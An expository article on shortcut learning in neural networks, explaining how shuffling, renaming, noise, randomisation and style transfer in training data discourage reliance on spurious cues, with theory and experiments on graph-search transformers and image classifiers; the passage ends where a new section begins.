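# Data perturbations that discourage shortcut learning in neural networks

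## What a shortcut is and how changing the training data can block it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a task using a cue that merely accompanies the right answer. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs the program on examples with known answers and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. It takes no account of how the network reaches a right answer. If the cows in a set of photographs nearly always stand on grass, a rule that detects grass will score almost as well as a rule that detects cows, and the network may learn to detect grass instead.

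*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies the rules a network might learn by which data they work on. Many rules fail even on the training examples. Some fit those examples but fail on new ones of the same kind, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the data change in some systematic way, while the solution the designers intended still works. This classification depends on the training distribution, which is the process that produces the training examples, including any accidental regularities. Test data from the same process are in-distribution, and data that differ from it in a stated way are out-of-distribution.

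Their toy demonstration used a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by location, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance once location no longer matched category. Shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fitted the training pictures equally well, and nothing in those pictures indicated that shape was the intended rule.

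A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but fails when a cue irrelevant to the task changes. A structural solution is a rule that computes the answer from the relations that define the task, so it still works when order, names or presentation change. The irrelevant cue may be positional, such as where an item appears in the input, or it may be a surface cue, such as texture, colour, wording or the names of symbols. Geirhos and colleagues point out that collecting more data of the same kind seldom helps, because the larger collection usually has the same biases. An alternative is a perturbation, a deliberate change to training inputs that makes a chosen cue less informative but leaves the correct answer recoverable.

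### A path through a listed graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a graph with the edges 4→9, 9→2, 2→7, 4→6 and 9→3, the path from 4 to 7 is 4, 9, 2, 7. Suppose the program that writes the training examples always lists the path's edges first, in the order of travel.

The model is a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. It receives the graph as a sequence of tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), for instance, represents each edge with three tokens (source node, target node, edge marker) and places the goal and the starting node after the list of edges. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a row of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the vectors and moves information between positions. Attention by itself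 takes little account of order, so designers add a position encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. A common version rotates the vectors by an angle that grows with position, which makes each comparison depend on the distance between two tokens.

When edges are listed in path order, the model can produce the path by copying. It writes down the starting node, then the second node of each edge in turn until it reaches the goal. This is right on every training example, but the model never checks that the 9 at the end of one edge matches the 9 at the start of another. It links items by their place in the sequence, which is called positional binding. The structural solution links them by matching content, which is called symbolic binding. It searches backwards from the goal, 7. It finds the edge that ends in 7, reads off its source, 2, then finds the edge that ends in 2, and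 continues until it reaches 4. It then reverses the result. In a tree, each node has only one parent, so there is only one path to follow upwards. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) treats this search and reversal as the rule a transformer should learn.

If the list is shuffled into 9→3, 2→7, 4→6, 9→2, 4→9, copying produces 4, 3, 7, which is not a path. Backward search still produces 4, 9, 2, 7. Copying still works after a random shuffle only if the three edges of the path land in the first three places in the right order, which has a 1 in 60 chance. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, shuffled their edge lists for this reason.

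Shuffling the list does not change the node names. If the same graph appears repeatedly, or if the generator numbers the nodes by depth, a model can learn that 2 comes before 7 without reading the list. Renaming the nodes prevents this. For example, if 4, 9, 2 and 7 become 11, 5, 14 and 1 wherever they occur, the path becomes 11, 5, 14, 1. But a model can still copy the path from a renamed list that is in path order. Because each change blocks only one of these shortcuts, *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025) applies both to every sample.

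Let f(G) be the model's answer for a graph G given as a list of edges. A structural solution is invariant to the order of the edges, meaning that f(σG) = f(G) for every reordering σ. It is also equivariant to renaming, meaning that f(πG) = πf(G) for every renaming π, so only the names in the answer change.

### Ways of changing the data

Shuffling and renaming both randomise a cue, giving it a value unrelated to the answer. The same method also works outside graph problems. *Beauty in the Eye of AI* (2026) trains a model to choose among eight drawings of the same network, and it shuffles the order of the drawings while keeping each label with its drawing. *ImmSET* (2026), which predicts whether an immune receptor recognises a given molecular target, receives the segments of the molecules in random order during training, so it cannot infer what a segment is from its position. Special tokens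 mark the segments instead.

A milder option is to weaken the cue with noise. If the generator shuffles half of the edge lists and leaves the other half in path order, copying gives the right answer on about 51% of training examples, while backward search gives it on all of them. Whether a network then stops using the cue depends on how hard backward search is to learn.

Hiding the cue may not work, because the model can infer it from other details. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that had learned to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not remove the bias, because the model inferred gender from other details, such as the names of all-women colleges. Hiding the cue can also remove information that the task needs. The language model BERT beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting the word "not", but deleting "not" would change the meaning of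 the argument. Similarly, stripping the position signal from every token in the graph would hide the order of the edges, but it would also hide which two nodes make up an edge.

Finally, one can present the same content in another form, such as describing the graph with sentences about roads instead of arrows. *KItCAT* (2026), a method for adding knowledge to language models, uses prompts to shuffle a text's sentences, replace its words or change its sentence structure. The prompts for rewording and restructuring require the meaning, facts and details to stay the same.

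Other perturbations have an equivalent of that condition, and meeting it can take a lot of data. Fan and Liu (2026), in *STAP*, predict which app a phone user will open next. They replace the apps in each user's history with random numbers so that the model can work on phones with entirely different apps. The numbers themselves carry no information about the apps, so the model has to infer each app's role from when the user opens it and what they opened before it, which takes a long history. Accuracy rose as the context was lengthened from 16 events and levelled off only after 4,096.

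| Perturbation | Heuristic blocked | What must stay intact for the answer to remain recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the edges of a listed graph | Copying nodes in the order of the list | The two ends and the direction of each edge; the start and the goal |
| Rename the nodes for each example | Remembering which name follows which; reading depth from numbers | A one-to-one renaming, the same in the edges, the question and the answer |
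| Permute the candidates, as in *Beauty in the Eye of AI* | Favouring one slot | The tie between each candidate and its label |
| Reorder molecular segments, as in *ImmSET* | Inferring a segment's role from its slot | The tokens that mark each segment |
| Assign random numbers to apps, as Fan and Liu do | Memorising particular apps | One mapping throughout a history, and a history long enough to show each app's role |
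| Move the object or swap the background of a picture | Classifying by location or scenery | The whole object, still visible |
| Add noise to colour or texture | Classifying by colour or texture | A legible shape |
| Reorder or reword a text, as in *KItCAT* | Tying a fact to one wording or one place in the text | Meaning, facts and details |

### Remedy and diagnosis

Shuffling the training data is a remedy for shortcut learning, since it changes which rules achieve a low error and hence what the network learns. Shuffling the test data doesn't change the network, but it can diagnose a shortcut. If a model trained on path-ordered lists does far worse on shuffled ones, it was relying on order. Success on shuffled lists means less if the model was trained on shuffled lists, because the test is then in-distribution with respect to order. Cohen and colleagues shuffle and rename in both training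 and testing, so their test measures transfer to new graphs, not to an unfamiliar style of listing.

How often a cue is randomised also matters. A generator can randomise it once and store the result, or randomise it again each time the network sees the item. A stored cue is arbitrary but constant, so a network that sees the item a thousand times can memorise it. Fan and Liu compared the two methods. When they drew a new mapping in each pass through the data, the model's first guess was right 68.95% of the time on a dataset with other users and other apps, compared with 62.12% when each user kept one random mapping throughout. (The paper gives the drop as 6.47 points, but these figures differ by 6.83.) The fixed version stopped improving after about 25 passes and overfitted, while the other kept improving for more than a thousand. *Beauty in the Eye of AI* takes an intermediate approach.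 It uses ten of the 40,320 possible orders for each of its 519 graphs, which gives 5,190 training samples.

Each item in a training set needs to appear in varied forms, even when the dataset as a whole is varied. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people and drew each sentence at random from about 50 templates, so the collection as a whole was varied. But in the basic version, each person had only one biography. The model memorised the biographies and then struggled to answer plain questions about the people in them, even after further training on questions about other people. Adding biographies of the same person with different wording or sentence order improved the answers considerably.

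### Testing for a structural solution

Out-of-distribution accuracy is the obvious measure of shortcut reliance, but the result depends on how the test data differ from the training data. A copying model will pass a test on larger graphs if their edges are still in path order. A low score can also have more than one cause. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) trained a large network on handwritten digits whose colour indicated the class. Its accuracy was 0.999 on coloured test digits and 0.384 on ordinary ones. Most of that drop is presumably due to reliance on colour, but ordinary digits also look unlike anything in the training set, and a single accuracy figure cannot separate the two effects.

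A sharper test is the cue-conflict test, which uses inputs on which the shortcut and the structural solution give different answers, so that the output shows which one the model used. The best-known example is a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The shuffled list above is another, since "4, 3, 7" indicates copying and "4, 9, 2, 7" indicates search. In a further experiment, Dagaev and colleagues put a short red line in training pictures of one class and a blue line in those of the other, then tested on three sets: lines as in training, lines swapped between the classes, and no lines. Comparing the first two sets with the third shows how much the cue helps and how much it misleads. A cue-conflict test can miss a third rule that nobody thought to put into conflict, if that rule happens to agree with the structural solution on the test items.

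Invariance of the output is easy to check because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. One can shuffle a graph a hundred times and see whether the answer stays the same. However, an answer that stays the same may still be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues also warn of excessive invariance, where a network is insensitive to features that should change its answer.

The remaining kind of evidence comes from the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a given piece of information from those activations. For the graph, they might train a probe to identify the edge 9→2 from the activations at the token 2. If the probe succeeds on new graphs, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

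Activation patching addresses that gap by intervening on the model's activations. The researcher runs the model on one graph, where the right next node is 9, and stores the activations. The researcher then runs it on a second graph, where the right next node is 6, but replaces one activation with its stored counterpart. If the output shifts from 6 towards 9, that activation helps to cause the output. This finding may not hold for inputs the researcher didn't try. Brinkmann and colleagues, for example, trained their model on shuffled lists but analysed it only on lists that run from the leaves of the tree to the root. Finding one mechanism also doesn't rule out others. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes an algorithm that explains almost all of its models' answers, but notes that the models may also use other heuristics on some examples.

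### Why invariance is not enough

In the five-edge graph, 4 leads to 9 or 6, and 9 leads to 2 or 3. Both 6 and 3 are dead ends, so a model that only avoids dead ends will write 4, 9, 2, 7 without using the goal. It will give the same path however the edges are reordered, and the corresponding path if the nodes are renamed. It therefore passes the invariance check, and it also passes the cue-conflict test against copying. If the edge 6→8 is added, avoiding dead ends no longer gives the model a reason to choose 9 over 6. Brinkmann and colleagues found this kind of fallback in their model, even though the edge lists were shuffled.

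*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives a purer example. Its transformers had to decide which nodes of a graph are connected, and the shortcut was to call two nodes connected if both had many edges. Edge counts don't depend on the nodes' names or order, so this rule is exactly as symmetric as the correct algorithm. It also works on most dense random graphs. The models scored almost perfectly on new graphs from the training distribution but close to zero on graphs made of two separate chains or two separate, fully linked clusters.

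Blocking a cue thus removes only one of the rules a network could learn, and the network may still learn another instead of the structural solution. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) found that on logic problems even the simplest statistics of an example can reveal a good deal about its label, and that BERT tends to use them; such features can be so numerous and complicated that removing them all from the training data is very difficult.

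## What theory says noise and randomisation do to a learner

Adding noise to a cue lowers the weight that a well-fitted model gives it, and usually also lowers accuracy on ordinary test data. Both effects can be calculated exactly when the model has only two inputs.

### A core feature and a shortcut

Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is y plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the shortcut is y plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.25. The sign of the core feature matches y 84.1% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matches it 97.7% of the time.

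The best classifier uses both the core feature and the shortcut. If a feature x has mean +μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1, with variance σ² in both, the log-odds of class +1 are 2μx/σ². These terms add up for independent features, so the best weights are proportional to mean over variance, which gives 1/1 = 1 for the core feature and 1/0.25 = 4 for the shortcut. The classifier adds the core feature to four times the shortcut and predicts +1 if the total is positive.

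When y is +1, this total has mean 1 + 4 = 5 and variance 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5. The mean is 2.24 standard deviations above zero, so the answer is right 98.7% of the time. If the shortcut is reversed at test, so that it equals −y plus noise, the mean falls to 1 − 4 = −3 and accuracy falls to 9%. Overfitting does not cause this failure, because no other rule does better on the training distribution.

Suppose instead that the training data contain extra noise of variance 3.75 on the shortcut. The shortcut's total variance becomes 4 and its best weight 0.25. Replacing the shortcut with values unrelated to the label reduces its best weight to zero. The table gives the accuracy on clean test data for these cases and two others.

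| Change to the training data | Weights (core : shortcut) | Accuracy, shortcut as in training | Accuracy, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 4 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| Noise of variance 0.75 on the shortcut | 1 : 1 | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| Noise of variance 3.75 on the shortcut | 1 : 0.25 | 89.3% | 77.2% |
| Shortcut fully randomised | 1 : 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Noise of variance 3.75 on both features | 1 : 1.19 | 97.0% | 43.6% |

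Full randomisation lowers in-distribution accuracy by 14.6 points. The shortcut's noise is independent of the core feature's noise, so a classifier that ignores the shortcut loses information about the label. But full randomisation gives higher overall accuracy than no perturbation when the shortcut is reversed in more than about one in six test items.

### Small noise as a penalty on sensitivity

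A similar result holds for neural networks, which are not linear, if the noise is small. Bishop (1995) showed in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* that such noise has the same effect as a penalty on how steeply the output changes with the input.

Take a network with one output f(x) and a target t. The error is E = ½⟨(f(x) − t)²⟩, where the angle brackets denote an average over the data. During training, each input receives a fresh noise vector ξ, whose components are uncorrelated and have mean zero and variance η². For small noise, the output is approximately

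f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢfᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢξⱼfᵢⱼ,

where fᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to input i, and fᵢⱼ is a second derivative. Put this into the error and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ vanish, and so do products of two different components. Each ξᵢ² averages to η², which leaves

E + (η²/2) Σᵢ ⟨fᵢ² + (f(x) − t)fᵢᵢ⟩.

The second term inside the brackets can be negative, so this is not yet a penalty. But for any given x, the network that minimises E outputs the average of the targets at that x. With noise, the best output differs from this average only by an amount of order η². At the minimum, then, f(x) − t averages to something of order η², and after multiplication by η² the whole term is negligible. (Bishop's formula has an extra factor of ½ in front of this term, apparently a slip, but it makes no difference because the term drops out.) The remaining penalty is

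(η²/2) Σᵢ ⟨fᵢ²⟩,

the average squared slope, multiplied by half the noise variance.

The result requires the noise to be small, have mean zero and be uncorrelated between inputs. Bishop also assumes a large data set and a network flexible enough to output the average target at every x. The equivalence applies only to the location of the minimum, so training with noise may take a different course from training with the penalty. A similar result holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, which penalises a low probability on the right label. Its penalty divides each squared slope by f(1 − f), so a given slope is penalised more where the output f is near 0 or 1.

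A linear model's slopes are its weights and its second derivatives are zero, so the formula is exact for noise of any size. In the two-feature example, adding noise of variance 3.75 to the shortcut increases the squared error by 1.875 times the square of the shortcut's weight.

In the last row of the table, the core feature receives the same noise as the shortcut, so the penalty shrinks both weights. With noise of variance v on each input, the best weights are 1/(1 + v) for the core feature and 1/(0.25 + v) for the shortcut. The shortcut's weight is larger for every v, so equal noise can bring the two weights closer together but can't reverse their order, and accuracy with the shortcut reversed stays below 50%.

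Uniform noise can also lower accuracy on clean data. In *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning*, Levi, Bloch and colleagues (2022) trained networks on noisy pictures of clothing and compared them with networks that received noise through a separate, adjustable connection. Both did about equally well on test pictures with the same level of noise as in training, but the networks trained on noisy pictures did significantly worse on clean ones. Levi and colleagues attribute the difference to the adjustable connection, which lets training turn the noise down.

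### Aiming the noise at the shortcut

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, add more noise where they suspect a shortcut. Their method encodes each picture as a short list of numbers, using a network that learns to reconstruct the picture from the list. The method encourages a disentangled code, in which each number controls a separate property, such as colour or shape. For each number j, it computes vⱼ, the size of that number's correlation with the label. It then adds noise with standard deviation αvⱼ to each number and trains a classifier on the noisy codes. A consistency term in the loss penalises differences between the classifier's outputs on the noisy and clean codes.

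An expansion like Bishop's turns this into the penalty

α² Σⱼ vⱼ² [½ JⱼᵀHJⱼ + λ‖Jⱼ‖²].

Jⱼ contains the slopes of the classifier's outputs with respect to number j. It is a column of the Jacobian, the matrix of all such slopes, which is why this method is called targeted Jacobian regularisation. H is the curvature of the cross-entropy loss, and λ is the weight of the consistency term. The factor vⱼ² concentrates the penalty on the numbers most correlated with the label.

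The proof has a gap because it assumes that the average change in the classifier's output is zero whenever the noise averages to zero. If the function is curved, a second-derivative term of order α² remains. Bishop's argument about average targets can remove that term, but only near the optimum. The consistency part of the penalty doesn't need that argument because it doesn't involve the label.

Pal and colleagues tested the method on coloured handwritten digits, where the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were flipped at random, so shape alone could give at most about 75% accuracy. Colour matched the label in 90% of training pictures and 10% of out-of-distribution test pictures. Ordinary training gave 83.2% accuracy in distribution and 27.3% out of distribution, while targeted noise gave 72.1% and 71.5%. Equal noise on every number in the code did not improve out-of-distribution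 accuracy. In the two-feature example, equal noise did raise accuracy when the shortcut was reversed, but never to 50%. Targeted noise also failed when the code mixed colour with other properties. When colour carried no information in training, the method lowered in-distribution accuracy to 68.8%, compared with 74.4% for ordinary training.

The method assumes that the property most correlated with the label is the shortcut. This is true of the coloured digits and the two-feature example. But if the core feature completely determines the label, it has the highest correlation and receives the most noise.

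Training data alone cannot show which feature is the core one and which is the shortcut. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) prove that for any learning algorithm, there is a family of distributions where one predictor is 90% accurate on every member, but the algorithm does no better than chance on one member after training on another. Their proof constructs two families that share a training distribution but need conflicting predictors. The two-feature example is ambiguous in the same way, because swapping the names "core" and "shortcut" would not change any training example. Whoever designs a perturbation must therefore know something about the task that the examples don't contain.

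The same paper also uses shuffling for the opposite purpose, to destroy the real signal. It shuffles image patches and short runs of words. A model that still predicts the label from the shuffled input must be using an irrelevant cue, and its predictions help to train a second model that avoids that cue. Shuffling can therefore remove the real signal along with the shortcut when order carries meaning.

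### Averaging over transformations

Shuffling a list of edges is not a small change to the input, so Bishop's expansion doesn't apply to it. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, analyse transformations that form a group, meaning that one can combine them and undo them. (Data augmentation is the practice of adding transformed copies of examples to the training data.) Reorderings form a group, and so do renamings. Let X be an example together with its label, g a transformation, and L(θ, X) the loss of a model with weights θ. Drawing a new random g each time the model sees an example amounts, on average, to minimising

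L̄(θ, X) = the average of L(θ, gX) over all g in the group.

For the five-edge graph, copying works in only one of 60 orders, so its averaged loss is high even if the original list was in path order.

Chen and colleagues assume that a transformed example gX has the same distribution as the original X, at least approximately. For rotation, this means that a rotated photograph of a bird must be about as likely to occur as an upright one. If the distributions match exactly, averaging the loss over the transformations leaves its expected value unchanged and reduces its variance, so the fitted model depends less on which examples happened to be collected. If they match only approximately, averaging also introduces a bias, and augmentation may do more harm than good. Chen and colleagues treat adding noise as a fundamentally different technique, because noise cannot leave a distribution exactly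 unchanged.

A positional shortcut violates the assumption that the original and transformed data have the same distribution. If the generator always lists edges in path order, shuffled lists never occur in the original data. Shuffling therefore blocks copying by changing the training distribution to one where every order is equally likely, not by lowering variance. This deliberately introduces a bias relative to the original distribution. The perturbation still has to satisfy a weaker condition, that the transformed example has the right answer.

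### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) describes this deliberate change in causal terms. An intervention sets a variable directly, regardless of what normally determines it. A photographer could break the link between cows and grass by placing each animal against a randomly chosen background. After the photographs are taken, pasting in random backgrounds has a similar effect. In the two-feature example, full randomisation breaks the link between the shortcut and the label, while added noise only weakens it.

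The simulation is valid only if the augmentation does not change anything the label causes. An animal's species affects its shape, so a background swap must not alter the shape. In the graph problem, the label is a path that depends on the edges, so shuffling must keep every edge intact.

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* also proposes choosing among candidate transformations by training a classifier to recognise the domain (the circumstances in which the data arose) and measuring how much each transformation weakens the signs of that domain. This test cannot show whether a transformation preserves the object, since a blank picture would also hide the domain. Judging that requires prior knowledge about the transformations.

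### Why a shortcut can win against a perfect feature

In the two-feature example, using the shortcut makes a classifier more accurate. In many tasks it doesn't, because other features fully determine the label. For example, the edges of a graph determine the path, and the hair in a photograph determines whether someone is blond. The best predictor for the training distribution then doesn't use the shortcut, so in principle removing the cue shouldn't reduce accuracy. Networks learn such shortcuts anyway, and there are two main explanations.

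In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. They generated data from two features and varied each property separately. They made a feature more available by multiplying it by a larger number, and less available by passing it through layers of a random nonlinear network. They then measured how much more a trained model relied on the shortcut than the statistically best linear classifier did.

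When the core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, networks could rely too heavily on a less predictive shortcut if the shortcut's scale was large enough. Deeper networks showed this bias more strongly. Linear models showed little of it, but adding one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks with two input features, where feature i has scale aᵢ and mean ±μᵢ. The linear network is equally sensitive to both features at any scale, while the ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aᵢμᵢ. For example, if both features have variance 1, one with mean 0.5 gives the right label 69% of the time and one with mean 1 gives it 84% of the time. By this formula, the ReLU network is still more sensitive to the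 less reliable feature once its scale is more than twice as large. The result relies on a simplified formula for the network and on small variation within each class. The difference in sensitivity also appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

A perturbation can therefore work by making a cue less available, even if the cue remains just as predictive. Hermann and colleagues found that, in pictures of birds on land or water, removing the background's colour or shrinking it improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

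The other explanation concerns the training procedure. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, gave a linear model 300 inputs. One was the label itself, as +1 or −1. Another was a shortcut, multiplied by 10, that matched the label in 90% of training examples. The other 298 were noise. The model could have reached zero error by using the label alone. After training on 1,000 examples, it classified all of them correctly. But on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, its accuracy stayed below 40% even after 50,000 training passes.

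When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy approaches the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. An example's margin is the label times the model's output, so it is positive when the answer is right. Using the label input requires a weight of 1. The shortcut's values are ten times larger, so using it requires a weight of only 0.1, but it misclassifies the examples where it disagrees with the label. The model can correct these exceptions by fitting their noise.

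With many noise inputs and few exceptions, a model can fit the training data with smaller weights by combining the shortcut with noise than by using the label input alone. For 1,000 noise inputs and 2,000 training examples, ten of them exceptions, I roughly calculate that the squared weights for shortcut plus noise sum to less than 0.2, compared with 1 for the label input alone. Puli and colleagues prove that, with a large enough scale, enough inputs and few enough exceptions, the shortcut contributes more to the model's output than the perfectly predictive label input does. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

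This is consistent with the finding of Hermann and colleagues that linear models are unbiased, because the classes in their data overlap. A linear model then has a single best solution, and multiplying a feature by ten just divides its weight by ten. When the classes are perfectly separable, many solutions fit the training data, and the preference for small weights determines which one the model learns.

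Randomising the shortcut works here even though the best predictor doesn't change. It turns about half of the training examples into exceptions, which makes fitting their noise far harder. Drawing new random values in each pass helps further, because an example that is an exception in one pass may not be one in the next.

Puli and colleagues change the loss instead of the data. Their losses fall as an example's margin grows but rise again once the margin passes a threshold, which pushes all margins towards the same value. In their linear task with fewer input dimensions than examples, only a model that relies entirely on the perfect feature can give every example the same margin.

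### Whether the structural solution can be learned

These results explain how a cue loses its value to a model, but they don't show that a network will learn the structural solution instead. In both linear examples, the core feature is already one of the inputs, so training only has to increase its weight. In the graph problem, no single input gives the next node on the path. The network has to learn to search backward using several layers of attention, and partial progress may barely reduce the error.

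Bishop's argument assumes a network that can produce the best output, and group averaging describes only the loss to be minimised. Neither shows that gradient descent, starting from random weights, will learn a search algorithm. Copying from an ordered list reduces the error early in training. Shuffling the list removes that easy gain, and in some experiments with small transformers this made the task unlearnable.

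The two-feature example also has only one alternative to the shortcut. A network trained on graphs has many, including the edge counts that Ye and colleagues found their transformers using. Removing one cue gives the others more influence, and according to Hermann and colleagues, an easily extracted cue can still outweigh a more reliable one that takes several steps to compute.

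## Experiments on images: texture, background, colour and noise

Photographs contain cues that people rarely notice but networks can learn to use. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, cut pairs of neighbouring patches from photographs and trained a network to predict which of eight positions the second patch occupied relative to the first. This is self-supervised learning, in which the labels come from the data itself. The researchers hoped the task would force the network to learn about objects, because two patches of a cat are much easier to place if one recognises the cat. Their network was convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters everywhere in an image.

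### Lens fringes and continuing edges

A network can use a line that runs from one patch into the next to work out how the patches are arranged, without knowing anything about objects. To prevent this, Doersch and colleagues left a gap of 48 pixels between patches 96 pixels wide and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. On some images, the network then used colour instead. Lenses focus different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras this shrinks the green part of the picture towards the centre. The network could use the separation between green and magenta to tell where on the lens each patch came from, and then work out the patches' relative position.

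To confirm this, they trained a network to predict the coordinates of single patches. On the best 10% of images its average error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre.

They tried two perturbations to suppress the cue. The first removes the green–magenta difference. For a pixel with red, green and blue values R, G and B, it computes m = (2G − R − B)/6, adds m to red and blue, and subtracts 2m from green. A greenish pixel with values (100, 160, 100) becomes grey, with values (120, 120, 120). The second keeps one random colour channel of each patch and replaces the other two with faint noise. Removing the green–magenta difference raised the coordinate error to 0.321, so it weakened the cue but may not have eliminated it.

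A different task on the same kind of photograph can allow different shortcuts. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (2016) trained a network to rearrange shuffled tiles. Adjacent tiles have similar brightness and contrast, which the network could use to match them, so the method standardised both within each tile. It also left gaps between tiles and shifted the colour channels. *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) trained a "lens", a component that alters images to remove shortcuts without needing them to be specified in advance. In the patch-location task, the lens mostly changed colour fringes at sharp edges. In the jigsaw task, it made diffuse colour changes towards the image borders, which suggests that the network had been matching colours across tiles. The lens could replace colour dropping but only partly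 replace the random shifts.

Dropping colour also discards information about objects. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) blurred only the colour component of its images, which removed the fringes but kept some colour information, and reported a moderate gain over untreated colour.

### Texture against shape

The picture of a cat with elephant skin comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). The paper studied convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. These networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings, which have little or no texture. But such pictures were also unlike the training photographs, so the low scores did not prove that the networks relied on texture.

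The researchers therefore built 1,280 cue-conflict images with style transfer, which redraws one picture using the surface patterns of another. They chose objects and textures that all four networks classified correctly when shown separately. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers. The other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

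To block the texture cue, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Training ResNet-50 on the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, raised its shape bias to 81%. The training and test images came from different style-transfer methods, so quirks of one method cannot explain the change.

They also checked that texture no longer solved the training task, using a modified network that processes an image only in windows of 9 × 9 pixels and cannot use long-range spatial relationships. The right class was among this network's top five predictions for 70.0% of images on ImageNet, but only 10.0% on Stylized-ImageNet. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 92.9% and 79.0%.

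The network trained only on repainted images was less accurate on ordinary photographs. Its first guess was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both datasets gave 74.6%, and further training on ordinary photographs raised this to 76.7%.

That last round may also restore the shortcut. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) took a network trained only on repainted images, which had a shape bias of 81.4%, and trained it further on ImageNet, where texture is informative again. Afterwards, 79.7% of its decisions on cue-conflict images followed texture.

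### Ordinary augmentations and texture bias

Style transfer produces images that don't look like real photographs. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) asked whether more natural changes would also reduce texture bias. They first trained networks to classify ambiguous images by either shape or texture. The fairest comparison used large letters made of small letters, with the large letter as the shape and the small one as the texture. Networks learned the shape task at least as accurately as the texture task, so the bias toward texture seems to come mainly from the training data.

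Random cropping, a standard augmentation, is one source of texture bias. Training programs usually cut out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the picture and enlarge it. A small crop may contain fur but only part of the animal's outline, so shape becomes a less reliable cue than texture. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 70.7%.

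Changes to colour and fine detail had the opposite effect from random crops. The table shows ResNet-50's results as the researchers added one change after another. The shape and texture columns give the percentage of all cue-conflict images to which the network assigned the shape label or the texture label.

| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Shape bias | Shape | Texture | ImageNet accuracy |
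|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes to 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

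Accuracy on human-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes also rose, from 22.4% in the first row to 30.5% in the last. Sketches contain little texture, so this supports the view that the networks used shape more.

However, shape bias is a ratio, so it can rise without much improvement in shape recognition. Sobel filtering, which emphasises edges, raised the ratio from 19.5% to 24.8%, but the network chose the right shape on only 1.1% more of the images and the right texture on 9.5% fewer. Even the network in the last row of the table chose neither the right shape nor the right texture on 38% of the images.

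### Whether using shape makes a network robust

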